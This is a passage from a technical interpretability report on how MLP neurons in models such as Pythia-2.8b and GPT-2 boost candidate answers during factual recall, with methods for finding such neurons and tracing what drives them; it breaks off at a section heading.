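In both MLP designs, the model answers at the relation token, so the neurons receive the relation from that token's own embedding. In a prompt that ends in "of", an attention head would first have to copy the relation to the final position. The proofs therefore show that neurons can use the relation explicitly once it is available at their position, and the attention-only designs show that factual recall doesn't require them to. None of the three papers looks for boosting neurons in a pretrained language model.

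### When the relation and its candidates coincide

So far the argument has assumed that a vector for the relation and a list of candidates are different things. They may not be. Write each attribute direction as

u_t = m + d_t

where m is the average over all members of R and d_t is what distinguishes candidate t from that average. The d_t add up to zero. A relation head that raises all candidates equally writes the sum of the u_t, and in this sum the individual parts cancel and leave only a multiple of m. The "list" of candidates is then a single vector. If the model's vector for the relation also points along m, every neuron that responds to one responds to the other in proportion. No experiment could separate the two, because there would be no difference to find.

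A second construction in Ravfogel and colleagues' paper comes close to this case, though they don't draw this conclusion from it. It covers relations whose answers don't overlap. Each subject has a code p and each relation a code q, both random strings of +1s and −1s:

| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the subject | p | 0 |
| Vector for the relation | 0 | q |
| Vector for the answer | p | q |

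Averaging the answers to one relation over many subjects nearly cancels the first part, because the codes p are random, and leaves a vector very close to the relation's own. With 16 relations and 4,096 subjects, the cosine similarity between this average and the relation's vector should be about 0.9996 (1 would mean the same direction). Even with 20 subjects, it should be about 0.97.

At the opposite extreme, all relations in their selection model share the same 4,096 possible answers, so the average candidate is the same for every relation and can't indicate which one the prompt is about. A neuron that responds differently to two relations must be reading something else. The distinction is equally clear in Vasudeva and colleagues' construction, where the relation token's vector is perpendicular to every attribute.

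Where a pretrained model falls between these extremes has to be measured, and it may differ between relations. Relation heads raise "city" more than London, which suggests that they write something besides the average candidate, but the direction for "city" could lie close to that average. The hypotheses are easier to tell apart when a head raises some candidates more than others. The strongest relation head on the Eiffel Tower prompt raises England and France well above most other countries, so the individual parts d_t don't fully cancel. A neuron whose activation depends on which countries are strongest must be reading candidates, even if the relation's vector points exactly along their average.

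## Why a neuron is harder to explain than an attention head

In some ways a neuron is the simpler component. It reduces the residual stream to a single number (two in gated models) and writes along one fixed vector, while a head in Pythia-2.8b can pass on 80 numbers from every earlier position. Yet Elhage and colleagues, who explained the heads of small attention-only models in detail, had much less success with MLP layers. Neurons are harder to explain partly because each applies a nonlinear function, and partly because there are so many of them and each may have several unrelated uses.

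### Dividing up the credit

Explaining an attention head means explaining where it attends and what it copies from there. If we hold the attention weights fixed at their values for a given prompt, the copying is matrix multiplication, so the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. For example, if a head adds 0.6 to the logit of "basketball" from the position of the word "sport", we can divide that 0.6 exactly among the components that wrote to the residual stream at that position.

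Researchers can also learn much of what a head does from its weights, without running a prompt. Elhage and colleagues multiply the embedding, the head's matrices and the unembedding to get a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of a given output token. A second table shows which tokens the head tends to attend to from each token. The attention weights come from a softmax, so where a head attends does not depend linearly on its inputs.

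Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) applied this to head 20 in layer 16 of Pythia-2.8b in *Fact Finding*, a Google DeepMind investigation of how the model recalls athletes' sports. This head takes the sport from the last token of the athlete's name. The researchers multiplied its weights by the unembedding columns for "baseball", "basketball" and "football", which gave a linear classifier with three outputs. When they used this classifier in place of everything the model does from layer 16 onwards, accuracy on their prompts fell only from 100% to 98%.

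A neuron's pre-activation can also be divided cleanly among its inputs, but its activation cannot. For example, a ReLU neuron might have a constant b of −2.5, with a relation head adding 2 to its pre-activation and a mixed head adding 1.5.

| Inputs present | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither head | −2.5 | 0 |
| Relation head only | −0.5 | 0 |
| Mixed head only | −1.0 | 0 |
| Both heads | 1.0 | 1.0 |

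Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when two attention heads are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either head takes the activation from 1 to 0, so each seems responsible for all of it. But if neither head is present, adding one changes nothing, so each seems responsible for none of it. Both calculations are correct, and the activation is a joint effect of the two heads. Gated neurons add another kind of joint effect, because one head may open the gate while another supplies the value that passes through it. Any method that assigns credit to single inputs therefore needs a rule for dividing the credit for joint effects.

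A neuron also has no attention weights to inspect. By the time it acts at END, attention heads have merged information from the whole prompt into one vector. To find out which words the neuron depends on, a researcher has to trace that information back through the heads that brought it there.

### How many there are

Pythia-2.8b has a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions and 32 layers. Each layer has 32 heads and 10,240 neurons.

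| | Per layer | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 32 | 1,024 |
| MLP neurons | 10,240 | 327,680 |

There are thus 320 neurons for every head. Chughtai and colleagues could learn a lot from the ten strongest heads on each prompt, but ten neurons may account for very little of what the MLP layers do.

The number of neurons also makes the input to each one harder to interpret. A neuron with 20 layers before it reads the sum of the embedding, 640 head outputs and 204,800 neuron outputs, all in 2,560 dimensions. That is 80 neuron outputs for every dimension, so they can't all have separate directions, and the sum alone isn't enough to identify which of them produced it. Elhage and colleagues expected this kind of crowding to make the residual stream unusually hard to interpret.

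### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate for several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features (properties of the text, such as "this person is an athlete") than it has neurons or dimensions.

For example, five neurons can represent only five features if each feature has its own neuron. If each feature instead activates a different pair of neurons, they can represent ten, because five neurons form ten pairs. Each neuron is then active for four features that may have nothing in common, such as rugby, tax law, Portuguese and semicolons. Identifying which of these is present requires looking at the other neurons.

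Representing each feature with a combination of neurons causes interference. Suppose one feature activates neurons 1 and 2, and another activates neurons 3 and 4. When both occur, the same neurons are active as when the feature for 1 and 3 occurs with the feature for 2 and 4. The scheme is useful when few features occur at once, which is usually the case because most topics are absent from most texts.

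Superposition can make boosting neurons hard to find. Suppose the MLP layers add 3 to the logit of every sport. Three neurons could add 1 each, or 3,000 neurons could add 0.001 each. In the second case, "boosting neuron" would describe a slight tendency that thousands of neurons share. Removing any one of them would have no noticeable effect, and the texts that activate it most might have nothing to do with sport.

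Some of a neuron's effects on the scores of possible answers are accidental. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02, so nearly every active neuron slightly raises or lowers the score of every sport. A small positive effect on "tennis" is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has anything to do with tennis.

### A head that researchers could explain

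*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the most thorough account of a single head and shows what the linear structure makes possible. It studies head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small on ordinary web text. This head lowers a word's logit when earlier components predict the word and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

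Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. To study where the head attends, the researchers used a token's unembedding vector as the input at the position it attends from. For 95.7% of tokens, that same token then got the highest attention score in the vocabulary.

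They tested the explanation by removing everything from the head's output except this behaviour. Let D_kept be the average change in the model's predictions when only copy suppression remains, and D_removed the average change when the head's whole direct effect is replaced by its mean. The share of the head's effect that the explanation covers is

1 − D_kept / D_removed

This came to 76.9%, and to 88.1% on the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly, so even this account is incomplete.

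The head is also known to respond to what earlier components have predicted, which a neuron would have to do if it composed directly with candidate answers. However, the match with attribute directions was imperfect. When the researchers limited the input that determines the head's attention to unembedding vectors present in the stream, they recovered less of its effect. A later component may therefore recognise a predicted word partly by something other than its attribute direction. If a neuron stayed active after the attribute directions of all sports were deleted, that alone would not prove that it reads the relation.

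Comparing a neuron's w_in and w_out with the vocabulary gives similar lists. The lists show which tokens' directions would raise the neuron's pre-activation and which logits its output would raise, but not which combinations of inputs occur in practice or are strong enough to activate it.

### The attempt to explain athletes' sports

*Fact Finding*, published in December 2023, tried to explain factual recall neuron by neuron. It started with several thousand athletes and kept the 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom Pythia-2.8b gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Every prompt began with the example "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf".

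The Google DeepMind team's first results were encouraging. Attention heads in the first two layers combine the parts of an athlete's name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. For two-token names, the team could keep only these five MLP layers, about 50,000 neurons, and still get the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered dataset.

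The stack has to be nonlinear because, in a linear map, the scores for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan add up to the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If the two real names both score highly for basketball, at least one of the invented names must too. The neurons therefore have to respond to combinations of a first name and a surname.

The simplest hypothesis was that single neurons detect these combinations and write everything the model knows about the person in one step. It made three predictions, and all of them failed:

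- The five layers should work in parallel, without using each other's results. Cutting the connections between pairs of layers made the model noticeably worse, especially the connections from layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. Neurons that mattered for one fact generally did not matter for another. The one moderate correlation was between the years of his NBA draft and an Olympic appearance.
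- The neurons that affect the answer most directly should detect the combination themselves. The team measured how much more active a neuron was for the full name than the separate effects of "Michael" and "Jordan" would predict. In the median case, the neuron's own nonlinear function produced only about 23% of this excess. Most of it was already in the neuron's input.

The second hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a vector unlike that of any other name, even one that shares a surname, and later layers look up the sport. If the early layers only scrambled names, they should treat known and unknown names alike, and a classifier shouldn't be able to read the sport there. But classifiers improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, and known names produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones. The early layers did break up the linear structure of the names, so a weaker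 version of the hypothesis, which the team found extremely hard to refute, may be true.

Neuron 6045 in layer 5 stood out from the rest. It was more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284.

The team asked whether this neuron only strengthens a baseball signal already in the stream, a question similar to the one about boosting neurons. Its input and output weights had a cosine similarity of 0.456, which suggests that it does strengthen an existing signal. But when the researchers removed its output direction and two other baseball directions from its input weights, it still separated baseball players from the others 83% of the time. It therefore responded to more than the signal it was amplifying. It was probably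 also polysemantic, because in Wikipedia text it was active on "External" in "External Links".

In the third post of the series, the lead author judges that the team "mostly failed" to explain how the five layers work. In the fourth, Google DeepMind argues that this may be unavoidable because the task is pure memorisation. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers is little help in guessing Donovan Mitchell's team. Google DeepMind argues that in such a task there are no general features for a model to compute along the way, so there may be no meaningful intermediate steps to find. A list of every neuron's activation for every athlete would describe the computation exactly but wouldn't make it easier to understand.

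This pessimism applies only partly to boosting neurons. *Fact Finding* studied MLP layers at the last token of the name, where the model must look up each athlete separately. At END, a neuron can raise the logits of all sports without information about who the athlete is. "A sport is wanted" is a general feature shared by thousands of possible prompts, and the model can reuse whatever it has learned about which words are sports. *Fact Finding* also measured direct effects at the final token as the difference between two sports' logits, which would miss a neuron that raised both equally.

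### Smaller circuits for grammar

Evidence from 2026 makes neurons look more tractable than they did in 2023. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. Their benchmark pairs sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and they measured the difference between the logits of "are" and "is". Some openings put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

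A circuit, in this context, is a subset of a model's components that reproduces a behaviour. To evaluate a circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of everything outside it with their averages and measured how much of the logit difference survived:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m_circuit is the logit difference with only the circuit intact, m_model is the logit difference of the full model, and m_none is the logit difference when every unit is set to its average value. Arora and colleagues also required completeness, which means that removing the circuit should do about as much damage as removing everything. With RelP, a gradient-based method for ranking neurons, about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures.

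Much of the improvement came from choosing the right units. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, after the output weights have mixed all the neurons together and added them to the coordinates of the stream. Those coordinates are not what this report calls neurons, and a single neuron affects nearly all of them. Using the neurons' activations before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. After the switch to RelP, circuits built from neurons were no larger than those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors in terms of more interpretable features. Many researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders because they considered neurons unusable.

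Two hundred neurons are still a lot to explain. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they also needed roughly 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject strengthen the signal that it is plural. The head carries this signal to the last token, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb, some of them by favoring the wrong form. Replacing the circuit's activations with their average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with activations from a matching sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical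 number moved the preference 83% of the way to the other verb. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 73% and 82%.

Yao and colleagues built this circuit partly by hand, adding some neurons that another method had found and removing three that made little difference. They do not claim to have the complete mechanism, and a second head and neurons at the preposition also carry information about grammatical number. Circuit size also changed during training. The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, and the number of neurons involved generally fell afterwards while accuracy hardly changed. In two of ten training runs of a smaller model, the number of neurons rose again after sudden increases in the loss.

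### From two outcomes to hundreds

Like boosting neurons, the eight neurons at the last token of Pythia-1b act on information that a head has brought there. This makes direct composition more plausible as a general arrangement. It is weaker evidence about what the head's signal represents, because agreement has only two outcomes. Yao and colleagues found that nearly all of the head's effect on agreement passes through one dimension of the 256 in its value vector. A signal that means "the subject is plural" could easily be the same as one that favours "are" over "is". With hundreds of countries, a list of candidates could more easily differ from a representation of "country".

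A single neuron can boost many candidates at once, so the larger number of candidates does not by itself require more neurons. Suppose the attribute directions of 200 countries are perpendicular unit vectors. A neuron that writes along their sum raises every country's logit equally. To raise each logit as much as a unit vector along that country's own direction would, the neuron needs an output vector of length √200, or about 14. A much shorter vector is enough if the directions have a large part in common. Selecting the right country is harder than boosting all of them, because it takes a different output for each answer.

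How often a behaviour is needed in the training text may matter more. Almost every English sentence requires agreement, so training may well dedicate neurons to it. Questions about sports or university affiliations are much rarer, so handling them with neurons that have other uses would harm the model's predictions less. This suggests more superposition in factual recall than in grammar, though none of these studies compares the two directly. Arora and colleagues' own study of state capitals, in which one prompt involved 257 neurons above their threshold, is a closer comparison.

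A more basic limitation is that the agreement benchmarks measure only the difference between two verbs' logits. A neuron that raises every candidate equally doesn't change this difference, just as it doesn't change the difference between two sports' logits. The circuits of 200 and 18 neurons could therefore omit such neurons without losing faithfulness. This makes the small circuits good evidence that a few neurons can control a choice between two candidates, but only indirect evidence about how many neurons raise a whole set of candidates above the rest of the vocabulary.

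## Finding the neurons that boost candidate answers

Before asking what drives a boosting neuron, a researcher has to find some. The search can start from what neurons write, because a neuron's activation and output weights determine its direct effect, whatever the neuron responds to. It takes six steps:

1. Choose a model and several relations. Pythia-2.8b allows comparison with the results for whole layers, and its training text is public, so researchers can count how often each word occurs. A recent model with gated neurons would show whether the findings carry over.
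2. Build R, the candidate set, from attributes that are single tokens.
3. Record the activation of every neuron at END on prompts about many subjects.
4. Score each neuron by how much more it raises the members of R than unrelated tokens.
5. Replace the activations of the highest-scoring neurons and check that the candidates' scores fall.
6. Repeat the measurements on subjects and wordings that played no part in the selection.

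Single tokens matter in the second step because a word fragment can be ambiguous. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, for example, the MLP layers raise "Aust", which could begin "Austria" or "Australia". Chughtai and colleagues left out attributes whose first token was a single character and had trouble with synonyms such as "football" and "soccer".

Whole words can be ambiguous too. Head 25 in layer 18 of Pythia-2.8b ranked eighth among the mixed heads on sport and country prompts, although it seems to specialise in transport and things people consume. The researchers attribute this to words that belong to both sport and transport, such as "Golf", which is also a car, and "track", which trains run on. A neuron that boosts vehicle words could similarly be mistaken for a sports neuron, so it helps to read the top tokens outside R as well.

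### The boosting score

Let a be a neuron's activation at END, and let C be a set of control tokens that have nothing to do with the relation. The score is

boosting score = a × (average of w_out · u_t over R − average of w_out · u_t over C)

In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 1.5. Its contribution to each token is the activation multiplied by the dot product.

| Token | w_out · u_t | Contribution |
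|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| tennis | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| golf | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| rugby | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| unrelated words (average) | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The four sports gain 0.495 on average, so the score is 0.495 − 0.03 = 0.465. If the prompt is about Michael Jordan, the correct answer, "basketball", gains the least of the four. The neuron still helps the model give that answer, because it raises "basketball" by 0.42 relative to unrelated words.

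An average doesn't show how many answers a neuron boosts. A neuron that added 1.98 to tennis and nothing to the other three sports would also average 0.495. Since a boosting neuron must raise many members of R, a researcher should also count how many members gain more than the control tokens do. Neurons that raise a single sport belong in a separate list, because many of them together could produce the same broad boost.

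Scoring a neuron by its weights alone requires no prompts and would give the example neuron 0.33 − 0.02 = 0.31. But this score would be the same even if the neuron were never active on questions about sport. It can also have the wrong sign in a gated model, where activations can be negative.

Subtracting the control average handles centring: if a neuron raises every token in the vocabulary equally, the two averages cancel, as they should. The attribute directions must include the learned rescaling in the final normalisation, or the dot products will give the wrong effect on the logits. Dividing by s, as in the formula for the direct effect, then gives the actual change in logits. All neurons on a given prompt share the same s, so this division affects the ranking only when averaging over prompts. The examples here use s = 1.

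### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, sorted neurons by the variance, skew and kurtosis of their output weights' effects across the whole vocabulary. Skew measures whether the extreme values lie mostly above or below the average, and kurtosis measures how much of the distribution lies in its extremes (a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3).

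| Type | Effect on logits | Statistical sign | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others alone | High kurtosis, positive skew | Raises numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years |
| Suppression | Lowers a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others alone | High kurtosis, negative skew | Lowers tokens that contain an opening bracket |
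| Partition | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest | High variance | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't |

In five GPT2-medium models with different random starting weights, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the layers, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the end. The pattern was much the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These are small, old models, but Gerstner and Schütze also found prediction and suppression neurons in the last layers of OLMo-7B, a model with gated neurons.

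A neuron that boosts sports should be a prediction neuron, but kurtosis alone could miss it. Suppose a neuron's effects on 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve, except that the effects on 20 sports are five standard deviations higher. The kurtosis rises only from 3 to about 3.2, because 20 tokens are a small part of the vocabulary. The boosting score detects this neuron easily because it averages over a list of sports chosen in advance. Kurtosis is more useful for finding categories that aren't already on a list.

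### Rare words and suppressed words

Poorly matched control tokens can make a neuron appear to boost the candidate answers when it doesn't. If every sport in R begins with a space and many control tokens don't, the partition neuron in the table gets a high score even though it has nothing to do with sport. The controls therefore need to match R in spacing and capitalisation.

The control tokens also need to match R in frequency. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. For example, neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia-410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Suppose a neuron of this kind adds 0.1 to a token's logit for every tenfold drop in frequency. If R is a set of sports and its members are 100 times rarer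 than the control tokens, the neuron scores 0.2. It would score the same for equally rare kinds of cheese.

The problem could affect many neurons. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) replaced each final-layer neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss on rare tokens. In both Pythia and GPT-2 models, about 1% of the neurons had an unusually large influence, but they found no such group for common tokens. In Pythia-2.8b, 1% is roughly 100 neurons in the last layer alone.

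Liu and colleagues used the absolute change in loss, which doesn't distinguish neurons that make rare tokens more likely from neurons that make them less likely. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) separates the two groups, and only the neurons that make rare tokens more likely would be wrongly counted as boosting candidate answers. Comparing Niger and Estonia with equally rare words that aren't countries would also help explain why the MLP layers favour rare countries over France.

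Suppression neurons cause errors in both directions. A neuron that leaves sports unchanged but lowers the control tokens by 0.465 gets the same score as the neuron in the example. If it lowers every other word in the vocabulary equally, the two neurons are equivalent. More often, it lowers a small group of words that is well represented in C. A large and varied control set is unlikely to overrepresent such a group.

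Conversely, the score can miss a neuron that makes the candidates more probable. If "the" is a strong competitor on a prompt, a neuron that lowers only the logit of "the" makes every sport more probable, but its score is close to zero. Leaving this neuron out is correct here because it doesn't boost candidates, but an account of everything the MLP layers do at END would have to include it.

### Confirming the score by intervention

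The fifth step changes a neuron's activation and lets the model finish its computation. The replacement value is usually zero (zero ablation) or the neuron's average (mean ablation). Zero ablation is simpler, but Arora and colleagues caution that it may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation depends on which texts supply the average. For the example neuron, with an invented average of 0.2 on general text, the replacements lower the sports relative to unrelated words by these amounts:

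| Replacement for the activation of 1.5 | Calculation | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.5 × 0.31 | 0.465 |
| Average over general text (0.2) | 1.3 × 0.31 | 0.403 |
| Average over sports prompts (1.5) | 0 × 0.31 | 0 |

Averaging over sports prompts, as in the last row, is an easy mistake. The MLP layers boost much the same sports for every athlete, so this average preserves the boost that the researcher means to remove. The average should come from general text or from prompts with other relations. Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation can also reveal a neuron with a fixed bias towards sports. For example, if a neuron's activation is 1.5 on all text, zero ablation produces a fall of 0.465 and mean ablation produces none.

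The outcome to measure is the gap between the average logit of R and that of the control tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) confirms the importance of a group of neurons by setting their outputs to zero and measuring the KL divergence, which reflects how far the predicted probabilities move. This is a reasonable test of importance, but a large divergence doesn't show which words became more or less likely.

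One can also remove only the neuron's direct path to the logits. For a single neuron, replacing this direct contribution with zero while holding s fixed gives exactly the change that the boosting score predicts, so it isn't an independent check. The total effect, which includes effects through every later component, is an independent check, but it can differ from the score for several reasons.

When a neuron is removed, later components may compensate for it, as in the hydra effect, so a real boosting neuron can seem to have little influence. A neuron can also act only through later layers. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that switch attention heads off by making them attend to the marker at the start of the text, from which heads copy very little. In GPT2-medium, neuron 3594 in layer 4 does this to head 0 in layer 5. A neuron that switched a relation head on would boost many sports,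 but only indirectly. It wouldn't count as a boosting neuron under the definition used here, although it would matter for a full explanation.

A third possibility is that the neuron acts through the final normalisation. Entropy neurons have large output weights that hardly affect any logit directly. Instead, they make the stream longer, which increases s and shrinks all the differences between logits. Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron with the opposite effect, and a neuron like that could be mistaken for a booster. Suppose the logits for sports are 8 above those for unrelated words, and s would be 5% larger without the neuron. Removing it reduces the gap to 8 / 1.05, about 7.62. This fall of 0.38 is almost as large as the example neuron's, even though the neuron writes nothing about sport.

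Stolfo and colleagues detect such cases by measuring a neuron's effect twice, once with s free to change and once with s fixed. The two results differed substantially for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small but not for 100 randomly chosen neurons, so holding s fixed is safe for most final-layer neurons.

### How many neurons to keep

Some neurons will score well by chance. If all the neurons in Pythia-2.8b had random output vectors, the best match with any given direction would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.09. A neuron that matches by chance still boosts the sports answers, but it isn't evidence that training produced neurons for this purpose.

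Scoring the same neurons on other sets of words gives a baseline. Random words make a poor comparison because their directions largely cancel when averaged, so every neuron scores low. Musical instruments or vehicles are fairer because the words in each set are related, as sports are.

There is no natural number of neurons to keep. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept different numbers from the top of the ranking and tested each selection on 40 new pairs. A researcher can do something similar here by removing the top 10 neurons together, then the top 100, then the top 1,000. The researcher can then compare how much the gap falls each time with how much it falls after removing all MLP neurons at END, and after removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers. Explaining neurons one at a time is realistic if 100 of them account for most of the boost,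 but not if it takes 50,000.

The top neurons' combined boost can exceed the layers' total because other neurons subtract from it. If some neurons boost the average sport by 5 and others reduce it by 2, the total is only 3. It therefore helps to list neurons with large negative scores separately.

Chughtai and colleagues' dataset has only 15 subjects for the sports relation, so testing on new athletes requires more prompts. New wordings should include some that don't end in "of", such as "The sport that Michael Jordan plays is". A neuron that boosts sports for new athletes but not in new wordings should stay in the sample, with a note of where it fails, because it may respond to candidates that attention heads supply only in the original wording. Discarding such neurons before examining their inputs would bias the sample towards neurons that use the relation explicitly.

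### Detecting a relation without raising its answers

Selecting neurons that are active only on sports prompts would find neurons that detect the relation, but these don't necessarily boost the candidate answers. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 whenever a prompt asks for a sport and 0 otherwise, and its output weights give 0.02 for both sports and unrelated words. It detects the relation perfectly, but its boosting score is 3 × (0.02 − 0.02) = 0. Its output might instead affect a later head or the final normalisation.

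Real neurons can also detect a pattern without boosting the corresponding answer. Neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small is much more active when a passage repeats itself and the model can predict the next word by copying. Stolfo and colleagues found that this entropy neuron makes the model less confident instead of promoting the word to be copied.

Gurnee and colleagues observed that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years is thus active mainly where a year is likely. By analogy, a neuron that suppresses sports could be among the most reliable detectors of questions about sport. Researchers select "relation-specific neurons" by their activity, so the selection can include neurons that suppress the candidates and leave out boosting neurons that are also active for other relations.

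## Tracing what drives a neuron

A boosting neuron's inputs determine when it raises the candidates favored by its output weights. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can divide the neuron's pre-activation exactly among the components that wrote to the stream before it. This shows which components drive the neuron directly, but not how the information reached those components.

### Splitting the pre-activation

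Layer normalisation divides the stream by some number k before the neuron reads it. If we hold k at its value for the prompt, the pre-activation at END is

z = (1/k) × [ w · e + Σ_h Σ_j a_hj (w · v_hj) + Σ_n g_n (w · w_out,n) ] + B

Here w is the neuron's vector of input weights, after we fold in the fixed operations of the normalisation. The other symbols are:

- e is the embedding of the last token, plus a position vector in models such as GPT-2 that add one.
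- a_hj is the attention weight of an earlier head h from END to position j, and v_hj is the vector that the head copies from there (x_j W_V W_O).
- g_n is the activation of an earlier neuron n at END, and w_out,n is its output vector.
- B collects the constants, which include the neuron's own bias and the biases of earlier layers.

Direct logit attribution is the same calculation with an attribute direction in place of w. Chughtai and colleagues split each head's effect on the logits by source token, and the double sum splits a head's effect on a neuron in the same way. A gated neuron has two input vectors, so it needs one such sum for each.

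For a neuron in the later layers of Pythia-2.8b, the sums have more than 200,000 terms, so a researcher has to group them. To test direct composition, the researcher should put the relation heads' terms in one group, whatever tokens those heads read. The researcher can then group the terms of all other heads by whether they come from the relation tokens or the subject tokens.

### Which heads a neuron can read

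The sums include only earlier components. For a Pythia neuron, these exclude the attention heads in its own layer, because each layer runs attention and the MLP in parallel. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) chose this layout for all their models in *Pythia* because it makes training more efficient.

GPT-2 and Llama models run the attention block before the MLP block in each layer, so a neuron can also receive input from the attention heads in its own layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give equations for this sequential layout, apply them to GPT-2 Small and note that Pythia is an exception. Arora and colleagues describe the same order for the transformers they study, which include Llama 3.1.

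Head 31 in layer 13 of Pythia-2.8b is a relation head for both sports and countries. Neurons in layer 14 are the first that can receive its output, whereas in a sequential model neurons in layer 13 could. So if the activation of a neuron in layer 13 rises and falls with the head's output, the head can't be driving the neuron, and both probably respond to some earlier signal.

### An example

The example neuron from the search for boosting neurons had an activation of 1.5. Suppose its pre-activation consists of the contributions below, with nothing from the embedding or the prefix "Fact:". They sum to 1.6, which GELU turns into about 1.51. The last two columns show what happens if we delete only one contribution.

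| Source | Contribution | Activation without it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation heads | +1.1 | 0.35 | 77% |
| Other heads, from the relation tokens | +0.7 | 0.73 | 51% |
| Earlier MLP neurons | +0.4 | 1.06 | 30% |
| Other heads, from the subject tokens | +0.1 | 1.40 | 7% |
| Bias | −0.7 | | |

The drops in activation add up to more than 160%. The relation heads supply 1.1 of the 2.3 units of positive input, a linear share of 48%, yet deleting them removes 77% of the activation. The gap comes mainly from the negative bias. The first 0.7 units of input only cancel the bias, and any input we delete is subtracted from the remainder.

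The size of a causal effect also depends on which other inputs are present. With the bias alone, the activation is −0.17, in GELU's shallow dip below zero. Adding only the relation heads raises it by 0.43, to 0.26, whereas deleting them from the full set of inputs lowers it by 1.17. A claim that relation heads "account for" some percentage of a neuron's activation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

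In a real model, deleting the relation heads would also change k. If the stream became 5% shorter, the other inputs would grow from 1.2 to 1.26, and the activation would fall to 0.40 instead of 0.35. The correction is small here, but it could be large for a component that makes up much of the stream's length.

A head might contribute 1.1 on every prompt, so a large contribution doesn't show that a neuron responds to the relation. Comparing prompts about the same athlete's sport and country, as in the definition of what drives a neuron, is more informative. Suppose that on the country prompt the four inputs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, in the order of the table. The pre-activation is then −0.2, and the difference between the prompts is 1.8. The relation heads supply 1.0 of this, or 56%. The neuron's own bias cancels because it is the same on both prompts.

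### Following the contributions further back

To explain the 0.4 from earlier MLP neurons, we need to find what drove those neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues trace such earlier influences by repeating the calculation. They find the largest contributors to a unit, then the largest contributors to each of those, and so on, discarding the weaker ones at every step.

Suppose 0.3 of the 0.4 comes from a single earlier neuron. That neuron's pre-activation is 1.0, made up of 0.9 from relation heads, 0.3 from other heads and a bias of −0.2. In proportion, 0.27 of the 0.3 is attributable to relation heads. If we delete the relation heads' input to both neurons, the boosting neuron's activation falls to about 0.13, a drop of 91% instead of 77%. The extra drop is an indirect effect, and only the 1.1 counts as evidence of direct composition as defined, so it is best to report the two figures separately.

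The same procedure works through a head. The vector at the word "sport" is also a sum, and multiplying w by the head's matrices gives the direction at that position that affects the neuron. We can then calculate how much of the neuron's input started as the embedding of "sport" and how much came from components that wrote to that position later. Even if it all started as the embedding, the head could still be passing the neuron a list of candidates, because it may turn "sport" into a vector that points towards tennis and golf.

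Discarding weak contributors keeps the calculation manageable, but their combined effect can be important. The remaining 0.1 from earlier neurons might come from thousands of them, each below any reasonable threshold. Researchers should therefore report how much of the pre-activation the retained terms account for at each step.

### Gradients

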